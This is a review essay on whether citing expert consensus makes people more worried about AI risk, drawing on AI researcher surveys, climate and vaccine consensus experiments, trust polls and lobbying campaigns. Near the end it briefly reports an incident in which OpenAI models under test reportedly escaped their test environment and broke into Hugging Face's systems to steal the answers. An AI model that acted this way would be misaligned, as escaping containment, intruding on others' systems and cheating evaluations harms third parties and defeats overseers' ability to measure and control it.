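# Telling people what AI experts think: consensus cues in experiments on AI risk persuasion

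## What a consensus cue is and what the AI versions report

A consensus cue is a message that reports what a group of experts believes without giving their reasons. Climate communicators have long used such messages, and some experiments now use them to study whether and how people come to worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Participants read a survey result, a probability, or a signed statement, with no account of how AI might do harm.

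AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, includes examples of both an argument and a cue in its list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. In one entry, the argument is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them competent enough to get their way, so the systems will end up controlling the future. The last entry, "expert opinion", reports that the median members of several expert groups put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at about 0.4% to 5%. A reader can dispute any step of the argument, for instance by doubting that AI systems will have goals that are bad for humans. The expert entry has no such steps, so a sceptic has to question the experts' judgment, as AI Impacts does in its counterargument that most of these groups have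 never demonstrated any skill at forecasting.

### Four forms of cue

The best-known consensus cue is the message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming. According to the gateway belief model, a theory from climate communication, raising perceived consensus (a person's estimate of how much experts agree) changes that person's beliefs and worry, which in turn change their support for action. A percentage like this suits a yes-or-no question. Readers learn what share of experts agree, but not how sure those experts are or how bad they expect the warming to be.

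Expert opinion on AI extinction is harder to report as a percentage of experts, because most experts answer with a probability and someone has to pick a cut-off. The main source here is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the survey in full. It found that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) adds that one in ten gave a chance of 25% or higher. All of these shares are accurate, and a persuader could cite whichever one suited their case.

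Answers to policy questions are easier to report as shares of respondents. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity and 38% said faster. The two questions differ too much for the gap to show that researchers changed their minds.

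A message can also summarise many people's extinction estimates in one number. An extinction estimate, which people in the field call p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI messages usually give a median (the middle answer) of 5%. The choice of summary matters because a minority of very high answers raises the mean without changing the median. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults in June 2023 about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%. Any one of those numbers alone doesn't show how widely the answers varied.

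A signed statement gives readers names, often impressive ones, but doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), for example, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. That number would be a majority of a workforce of two thousand, but only about 6% of a workforce of twenty thousand. Some signers also added comments, so the page combines a consensus cue with arguments. Dawn Song, a computer scientist, pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software.

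Some messages cite a single named expert. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported rising public questions about p(doom) after the company's warning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. From such a message, a reader learns that a person close to the technology is frightened of it, but can't judge how typical that person is. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists much higher estimates from two other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance at about 50% with no time horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly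 puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates are hard even to rank because their dates and conditions differ so much.

Advocates tend to mix the forms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its claim of a "broad consensus" with the 2023 statement, the 38% share, and the personal estimates of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10–25%). That may be sensible advocacy, but if a mixed message persuades people in an experiment, researchers can't tell which form persuaded them.

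### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit based in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble on the Center's page, *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was meant to open up discussion of risks that people find difficult to raise, and to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take them seriously, so the organisers intended it as a consensus cue from the start.

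The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the most prominent signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Meta's leaders had not signed. The Center verified signatures by email or personal contact.

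Not all the signers are AI experts. The Center sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI. Citing the whole list as expert opinion therefore slightly exaggerates the signers' expertise.

Signing the statement commits a person to little. The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about, and a company head who signs it promises nothing about the company. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign sincerely, since even a small chance of extinction might deserve priority. The comparison with nuclear war is also about priority, not the size of the risk. The headline of the Center's own press release blurred this distinction by putting the risk of extinction from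 AI "on scale with nuclear war".

Rethink Priorities showed the same sentence to Americans in a poll, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. Yet the poll also estimated that, in daily life, 68% of US adults worry at most a little about harm from AI. People can evidently endorse the statement without being very concerned, so an experiment that measures success by agreement with a sentence like this may not show that people became more worried.

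### The AI Impacts researcher survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by contrast, starts from a defined population. In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. The organisers offered payment and, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains, described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Both steps were meant to keep people already worried about AI from being overrepresented in the sample.

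A random portion of the sample answered the headline question, which was how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others answered a version about human inability to control AI systems, or one covering only the next hundred years. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

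| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances (headline) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the headline, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The share that belongs with the familiar 5% and 16.2% is therefore 47%, while the 38% that *An International Agreement* quotes comes from the broader question. Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in their abstract but "greater than" 10% at one point in the text. "At least" has to be correct, because the median answer to the question about control was 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of people had answered above 10%.

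A message built on the 5% median leaves out much of what the same researchers said. On the broader question, 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median also dates from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and announced those results as "coming soon", but papers from late 2025 and 2026 still cite the 2023 round. Critics object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat.

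### How researchers test a message

To test whether a cue changes people's minds, a researcher recruits many people and randomly assigns them to groups, called arms, that each read a different text. One arm might read the 5% median, another an argument about how AI could escape control, and a third a control message on an unrelated subject, ideally of similar length. Random assignment should make the arms similar in age, politics and prior worry about AI. If the cue arm ends up more concerned than the control arm, by more than chance would explain, the cue is the likely cause.

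The researcher can measure concern once, after the reading, or both before and after. Measuring twice is more precise because each person's first answer serves as a baseline. But it also makes the paragraph's purpose easier to guess, since participants answer the same question about AI risk before and after reading about it.

Measuring before and after does not replace a control arm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University with a version of the AI Impacts headline question. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers, so these were not typical listeners. If a single audience changes its answers over an evening, the cause could be what the speakers said, the mood of the room, or answering the question a second time.

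Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two arms' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The AI Impacts survey provides an example because it assigned its question versions at random. Asking about human inability to control AI, instead of AI advances in general, raised the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. The standard deviation was around 24 percentage points, so d is about 0.13. That is a small effect, but the median doubled from 5% to 10%, probably because people answer in round numbers. (The rise is odd, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction.) Grace and colleagues also tested whether adding one example to the definition of AI safety research changed how much priority respondents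 wanted society to give it, and found an effect indistinguishable from zero (d = −0.03).

Even a clean difference between arms may not mean that participants changed their minds. Participants sometimes give the answer they think the researcher wants, and studies of consensus cues are especially prone to this problem. Someone who has just read that the median researcher says 5% can repeat that number when asked what experts think, which shows only that they read the text. Answers about the person's own worry are somewhat better evidence. Answers collected days later are better still, as are choices that require participants to give something up, such as donating part of their payment to a cause.

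People who use these cues mostly want to know whether someone who learns of the 5% or sees Hinton's signature ends up more worried than someone who read about something else. A less obvious question is whether the cues also change the views of the experts themselves. Only 10.3% of the survey's respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, so many AI researchers may depend as much as the public does on what they suppose the field believes, even though the survey describes their colleagues and they may have answered it themselves.

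## The view that learning of expert agreement opens the way to concern

The best evidence that a consensus cue can raise concern comes from climate research. For more than a decade, psychologists have told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, then measured how their views change. People greatly revise their estimates of how many scientists agree. Their own belief in climate change and worry about it usually increase too, but only slightly. People who cite experts to raise concern about AI are counting on a similar effect.

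### How the gateway belief model works

Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites survey figures showing that only 12% of Americans put agreement at 90% or higher. In the gateway model, a consensus message gives people the true figure, and they raise their estimate. They then become surer that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and they worry about it more. Both changes make them more willing to support public action. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because, in this theory, the message changes people's other views only by changing that estimate first.

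van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, point to two rules of thumb to explain how scientists' beliefs influence other people's, that consensus implies correctness and that experts can be trusted. Someone who can't assess a climate model saves a great deal of effort by following these rules, and will often end up nearer the truth. They also draw on research into social norms. For example, many people overestimate how common binge drinking is, and learning the real figure often changes how people behave. Beliefs about what other people think are also easier to change than beliefs tied to one's politics.

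Frank Luntz, a political strategist, had much the same theory in 2002. He advised his readers to keep scientific uncertainty at the centre of the debate, because he expected the public's views on global warming to change accordingly if people came to see the science as settled.

Van der Linden and colleagues expect the effect to weaken at each step. The message tells people what scientists have concluded but not what anyone should do, so it should change people's estimates of agreement most, their beliefs about the climate less, and their support for action least.

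### What the climate experiments found

The 2015 experiment tested eleven versions of the message on an online sample of 1,104 Americans. Some participants read a plain sentence, others saw a pie chart or a metaphor, and a control group saw no consensus message. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. Across the sample, the average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%. Belief that climate change is happening rose by 3.9 points, belief that humans cause it by 4.0, worry by 4.5 and support for public action by 1.7.

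Those rises include any change that would have happened without a message, so the statistical model that van der Linden and colleagues fitted to the data is more informative. People who saw a message raised their estimate of agreement by 12.8 points more than the control group did. Each extra point was associated with 0.12 of a point more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 of a point more belief in human causes, and 0.07 of a point more worry. The two beliefs were in turn associated with a little more worry. Multiplying the coefficients along each path and adding the results gives about 1.5 points of extra belief that climate change is happening, 1.3 points of extra worry and half a point of extra support for action, so even if the model is entirely right, a large correction to people's estimates of agreement adds very little support for action.

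The 2019 replication is a stronger study. It had 6,301 American participants, half of whom read the 97% message while the other half, the control arm, did a short word-sorting task. To hide their purpose, the researchers mixed the climate questions with others about drunk-driving rules and the Apple Watch, claimed to be showing each person a random statement from a large database, and asked about a new Star Wars film before returning to the climate. Estimates of agreement rose by 16.8 points in the message arm and 0.6 in the control arm. Worry rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale in the message arm and 0.18 in the control arm. Without the control arm, the message's estimated effect on worry would have been 0.28 points instead of 0.10.

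Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) extended the test beyond the United States in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Of the 10,527 people they recruited, 72% underestimated the consensus, and the average estimate across the whole sample was 12 points too low. The samples were young and well educated (68% had a degree), so they don't represent their countries. About 3,500 people read the 97% message, and about as many read a control message.

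The effects in these two experiments are closer in size than the published figures suggest. In the 2019 replication, van der Linden and colleagues divided each difference by the standard deviation of the *changes* in people's answers, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the answers themselves because most people barely change. The middle column of this table shows the effect sizes calculated with the standard deviation of the answers, as in the definition of d given earlier.

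| Outcome | US replication, as published | US replication, rescaled | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On a common scale, the two studies have nearly the same results for everything after the first step. Worry changes roughly a tenth as much as perceived consensus does, or less. The effect on worry in the 27 countries is small, and its confidence interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.10), but in a separate Bayesian analysis the data were about five times more likely if the message raises worry than if it does nothing. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for action, but their interval (−0.03 to 0.08)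 doesn't rule out an effect as small as the one in the American study.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, shows the same drop. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12, in a unit almost identical to d. The results for climate change and modified food were very similar, which is relevant to whether the method would work for other subjects. There were too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion about it.

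To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as small as a d of 0.05 by comparing two arms' final answers, a researcher needs about 6,300 people in each arm. Measuring everyone before and after, as in the American replication, reduces that to about 1,300. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a consensus message inside a news article and found that it raised perceived agreement as effectively as a bare statement did, but that neither changed any other attitude to climate change. But with 1,048 participants across four arms, they could easily have missed effects of the size in the table. An experiment on AI with a few hundred people per arm would probably miss them.

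Supporters of the method reply that small effects can still be worth having. The message is a single sentence that costs almost nothing to repeat, and opinion on climate change is hard to shift by any means. Van der Linden and colleagues calculate that a d of 0.15 is roughly the difference between 50% and 54% public support, a wider margin than the one that decided the Brexit referendum. By the same conversion, the effect they found on support for action would be one to two and a half percentage points, depending on the column of the table used. Campaigns do spend money on margins like that, but nobody has shown that repeating the message increases its effect or that the shift in worry lasts.

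Većkalov and colleagues also tested an "updated" message that more closely resembles the AI versions. Besides the 97% figure, it reported that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This raised people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis (d = 0.23), but did no better than the plain message at raising worry, belief in a crisis or support for action. Participants may already have had the crisis figure about right, leaving little to correct. The 88% figure may also have made it clear that some experts disagree. Either problem could weaken a message about AI, which has to report how serious experts think a danger is, and usually reports a median of 5% rather than 97% agreement.

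### What readers conclude about the scientists

The model treats a consensus message as evidence about the climate, but it is also evidence about climate scientists. If 97% of them agree, that may be because they are good at finding the truth or because they share a bias. A reader who favours the second explanation has little reason to be persuaded.

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) measured both reactions in a representative sample of 2,545 Americans. They asked participants to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed on human-caused climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief in it, the scientists' skill (how likely an unbiased scientist is to discern the truth) and the scientists' bias (how likely a scientist is to express an opinion whatever the evidence). Among the 847 people who received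 no further information, each additional percentage point of agreement raised belief in climate change by an average of 0.24 points. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who accept climate change by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11.

The rise in perceived skill helped the message more than the rise in perceived bias hurt it. Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for about 45% of the message's effect on belief. In two further American samples the share was 40% and 9%, so the mechanism's importance is quite uncertain. Reactions also varied between people. For about a quarter of participants, belief fell on average as agreement rose, and for 54% it fell when the hypothetical figure rose from 97% to 99%. Some of this must be noise, since few people place a slider consistently five times in a row. But changes in how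 people saw the scientists predicted changes in belief better than age, education or party did.

Communicators can work on this directly. Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised belief by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale beyond the effect of the consensus figures. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias probably raised perceived skill slightly but barely changed perceived bias, and its effect on belief was uncertain. For AI, the choice of expert may matter as much as the number. Readers can take the signatures of AI company heads on the 2023 statement as a sign of inside knowledge or as a sales pitch for a powerful product.

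### Doctors' agreement about COVID-19 vaccines

Nearly all of this evidence consists of answers people gave minutes after reading a message. The most impressive exception is a Czech study, *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022), which followed people for nine months and recorded whether they got vaccinated.

They first established that there was a consensus by surveying doctors in February 2021 through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. Only about a quarter of the doctors contacted replied, but doctors' actual vaccination rate later reached 88%, so the result seems not to have been misleading. The researchers then asked 2,101 Czech adults to guess the result.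 The average guess was that 57% of doctors wanted the vaccine, and the most common guess was 50%. The gap between the average guess and the survey result was much wider than the 12 points in the 27-country climate study, which left more room for a correction to change people's estimates.

In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of the adults three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later this group's estimates of doctors' support were 5 to 6 points higher than the control group's. Most people weren't yet eligible for a vaccine, but a difference in vaccination emerged as eligibility widened. From July to the end of November, the people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose. Since 70–75% of the control group got vaccinated, the charts persuaded roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.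 The estimated difference is 3.5 points with the control variables the researchers had chosen in advance, and 4.4 points after adjusting for the fact that the chart group, by chance, started out slightly less vaccinated and more doubtful about doctors' views.

Participants reported their own vaccinations, so some might have lied to please the researchers. To check, Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask the same people again. Only two who had reported being vaccinated now said they were not, one from each arm. The researchers also asked for details from official vaccination certificates, and the chart group was no less willing or able to provide them. The effect was concentrated among people who had underestimated doctors' support and had not planned to get vaccinated, as the gateway theory predicts. The researchers treat these subgroup results as tentative.

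This is the strongest single result in favour of consensus cues, and it is better than one would expect from the climate results. A fairly modest lasting shift in perceived consensus was accompanied by a real change in behaviour. The design suggests that the charts had advantages a climate message lacks.

They reported what doctors would do for themselves and recommend to patients, so they were close to advice. The decision was also personal, free of charge and only weeks or months away. Someone who becomes worried about AI has no step to take that is comparable to going to a clinic.

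Other vaccine studies are less encouraging. The title of *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* (2024) states its main finding. Its experiments took place in December 2021, when the average vaccination rate in rich countries had reached 73%, so most of the people whom doctors' opinions could sway may already have been vaccinated. An earlier American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), found that the message improved attitudes and weakened belief in a link between vaccines and autism, but its sample was small and unrepresentative.

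### Whether the chain is causal

The legal scholar Dan Kahan criticized the model in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017). He reanalyzed the data from the 2015 experiment and reported that people who saw a consensus message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. On this reading, the message had changed little of note except what people thought scientists believed, and a badly specified statistical model had hidden this. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the experiment had influenced key beliefs directly and support for action indirectly, as the theory predicts.

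A study can find an indirect effect without finding a total effect. The message might raise support through worry and lower it by some other route, or the total effect might be too small to detect in a sample of 1,104. Kahan's objection still matters in practice, because a campaigner gains nothing from an indirect effect that something else cancels out. The 2019 replication answered much of this objection. It had nearly six times as many participants and found significant differences between the two arms on every outcome, including support for action.

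Those differences show that the message works a little, but not that it works in the order the model describes. Van der Linden and colleagues rely on mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides a message's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Random assignment guarantees only that the message caused the changes between arms, not that a rise in perceived consensus caused a rise in worry or that a rise in worry caused a rise in support. Agreeable participants might raise all three answers out of general goodwill, and the analysis would still show a chain from perceived consensus to worry to support.

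van der Linden and colleagues concede the point for the last link. To establish it, they write, researchers would have to run separate experiments that change people's beliefs and worry independently and see whether support follows. Their own replication also departed from the original model in one respect, since perceived consensus predicted support for action even after they accounted for belief and worry. Later studies have mostly repeated the method. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two American experiments (207 and 755 people) and found that misinformation lowers perceived consensus and that support for action falls with it. That the pattern also runs in reverse is reassuring, but the later links have the same weakness.

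How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A campaigner who wants to know whether the message raises worry can look at the difference between the arms and ignore the mechanism. But the mechanism matters to a researcher who wants to use perceived consensus as a stand-in for concern, because the climate evidence gives only weak grounds for expecting that people who learn what AI experts think also become more worried.

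### Whether group identity blocks the message

Kahan's other objection draws on the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people judge evidence partly by whether it suits the groups they belong to. A conservative whose friends all dismiss climate change has good social reasons to keep dismissing it, and may react to the 97% figure by distrusting the scientists. In the worst case, the message would push the two political sides further apart.

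Consensus messages seem to backfire only rarely. In both American experiments, Republicans and conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats and liberals did. In the 27-country study, the message worked at least as well on right-leaning people and people with little trust in climate scientists as on others. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. They found no evidence that the messages backfire, though they allow that the messages may irritate some conservatives.

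Part of the explanation is that conservatives had more room to raise their estimates. In the 2019 study they started at 62%, while liberals started at 76%. Van der Linden and colleagues add that accepting a fact about scientists doesn't threaten anyone's identity. People can accept that climate scientists believe in global warming without believing in it themselves.

That explanation is plausible, but it leaves a gap in the reply to Kahan. If conservatives accept the figure because doing so commits them to nothing, their own views may not change. In the 2019 data, conservatives learned more about the scientists but showed no reliably larger change in their own beliefs, worry or support. Orchinik and colleagues also cite research across 63 countries in which consensus messages worked among liberals but not among other groups. So group identity rarely makes the message backfire, but it may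 well stop people from acting on what they have learned.

Kahan also doubts that results from controlled experiments carry over to ordinary life, where people hear rival messages and have loyalties to express. Some evidence supports this doubt. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) found that showing people misinformation alongside the consensus message largely cancelled the message's effect, although warning them in advance preserved up to two-thirds of it. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) tested the message on people's doorsteps and reported that it still changed beliefs. The experiment included only 158 people, too few to measure effects as small as those in the large surveys.

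Kahan also argues that the scientific consensus on climate change has been public for decades, so if hearing about it changed minds, more minds should have changed. Van der Linden and colleagues blame organised misinformation for the slow progress, and point out that both perceived consensus and belief in human-caused climate change have risen in the United States since 2010. Two trends that rise together prove little about which caused which, so this historical argument gives little support to either side.

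### Briefing lawmakers about AI

People who campaign on AI risk already act as though citing expert opinion makes others more willing to listen. ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), is the most systematic of these campaigners. Its staff say they open meetings with lawmakers by citing the 2023 statement. Their reasoning resembles the first step of the gateway model. According to ControlAI (2026), Nobel Prize winners, leading AI experts and the heads of AI companies have all warned of extinction, yet most decision-makers still don't know this. Researchers have begun applying the gateway model to AI as well, though *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) used it to increase support for AI, not worry about it.

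Relying on expert agreement would suit a politician. A lawmaker with half an hour and no technical training can't check an argument about how AI systems come to pursue their own goals, but can recognise the names on a list. Famous signatures also make it less embarrassing to take an outlandish-sounding subject seriously.

ControlAI has achieved a lot for a small organisation. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In Britain, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 parliamentarians had signed its campaign statement by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Almost all the contact began with unsolicited approaches, and the article puts the signing rate at about one in two. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also credits the campaign with prompting two debates in the House of Lords,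 which take more effort than signing a statement.

None of this isolates the effect of citing experts. The lawmakers who signed had first agreed to a meeting about AI risk, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. In the meeting they heard arguments as well as experts' names, from someone who could answer their questions and who then asked them to sign. AI was also constantly in the news during those months. The article on ControlAI's outreach compares the campaign with other British campaigns that sought parliamentarians' endorsements, which helps in judging whether 125 signatures is a lot but doesn't show why the lawmakers signed. To measure the effect of citing experts, ControlAI would have to open some meetings, chosen at random, with the 2023 statement and the others without it.

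## The view that citing experts adds little to showing what AI does

Campaigners have some reason to doubt that citing experts makes messages about AI risk much more persuasive. Unlike climate scientists, who study a danger that other people cause, many AI researchers are building the thing they warn about, and some of the most prominent people giving these warnings run companies that sell it. If the public doesn't much trust them, a consensus cue is unlikely to persuade many people, and a campaigner may do better to describe something an AI system has done.

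### How far Americans trust AI scientists

The best measurements come from surveys of US adults that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran between 2023 and 2025. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. Respondents rated 13 qualities from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for seven of them, and higher is always more favourable.

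| Quality | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Mistakes come to light | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| Their work benefits me | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.88 |

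AI scientists scored 0.65 points lower than climate scientists for trustworthiness, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation, judging by the published standard errors. The gap for competence was only 0.18 points. People therefore mostly doubt AI scientists' motives and prudence, not their skill. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, and Walter and colleagues identify worry about these as the main reason for their poor overall rating. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, and 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes.

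Different halves of the panel rated climate scientists and AI scientists, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024). The ratings in the table are also 15 months apart, but that gap probably doesn't matter much, since AI scientists had already scored 2.99 for trustworthiness in February 2024, three months after the climate survey. Their score of 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the average American is lukewarm about AI scientists rather than hostile to them.

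Low trust weakens a cue more than an argument, because a cue has no steps for readers to check. Its value depends on how likely experts would be to raise the alarm even if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and expects experts to raise the alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, hearing the alarm should raise the reader's estimate to about 31%. If a more cynical reader thinks people in AI enjoy making their products sound powerful, and so replaces the 20% with 60%, the estimate should rise only to about 13%. Extra signatures won't help much if the cynic thinks all the signers have the same motive.

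It is less clear whether people discount warnings about AI in this way. Their main complaint about AI scientists is that the work will cause unintended harm, which is close to what the warnings claim. Someone who believes that may take an AI researcher's warning as an admission and find it more credible. Distrust also did little to weaken the effect of the climate message in the 27-country study, perhaps because distrustful people had more to learn about how much scientists agreed.

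Sceptics have better evidence: worry about AI hardly depends on attitudes to science. Eom and colleagues scored respondents on the "cultural authority" they grant to science, which combines trust in science, deference to scientists and confidence that science benefits society. Among the lowest scorers, 53% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 48% of the highest scorers. People don't seem to have come to worry about AI by deferring to scientists, though we can't tell much from this about whether a new message from scientists could worry them more.

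Politics should be less of an obstacle for AI than for climate change. On the combined scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but in 2025 they rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. In Eom and colleagues' survey, nearly half of Democrats and nearly half of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. But liberals and conservatives reacted differently when a research firm presented them with warnings from the heads of AI companies.

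### Company leaders and the Hugging Face incident

The firm, Engagious, ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants continuously adjust a dial or an on-screen slider to show how they feel about a script as they listen to it. The researchers average the scores moment by moment to find which lines people respond to well or badly. Discussion with the participants then helps explain why.

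In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

Between the rounds, more details emerged about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts how OpenAI models that were taking a test escaped from the environment set up for it, then broke into Hugging Face's systems in order to steal the answers. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of the incident, and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. The risks now seemed real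 to people, whereas in the first round they had sounded like conjecture.

An obvious explanation is that accepting an executive's warning requires trusting the executive's judgment about the future, while accepting the Hugging Face story only requires believing that it happened. Listeners still have to take somebody's word for it, since few of them could investigate the attack themselves.

But the comparison is weak evidence. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, so the August participants may have been easier to persuade from the start. It also changed other parts of the script. In the first round, the line that AI makes people dumber had been unconvincing because users didn't think it was happening to them. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction,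 which may have made people who already thought so less resistant. Engagious's summary gives neither the scores nor the number of participants, so it is hard to know what "sizable" means.

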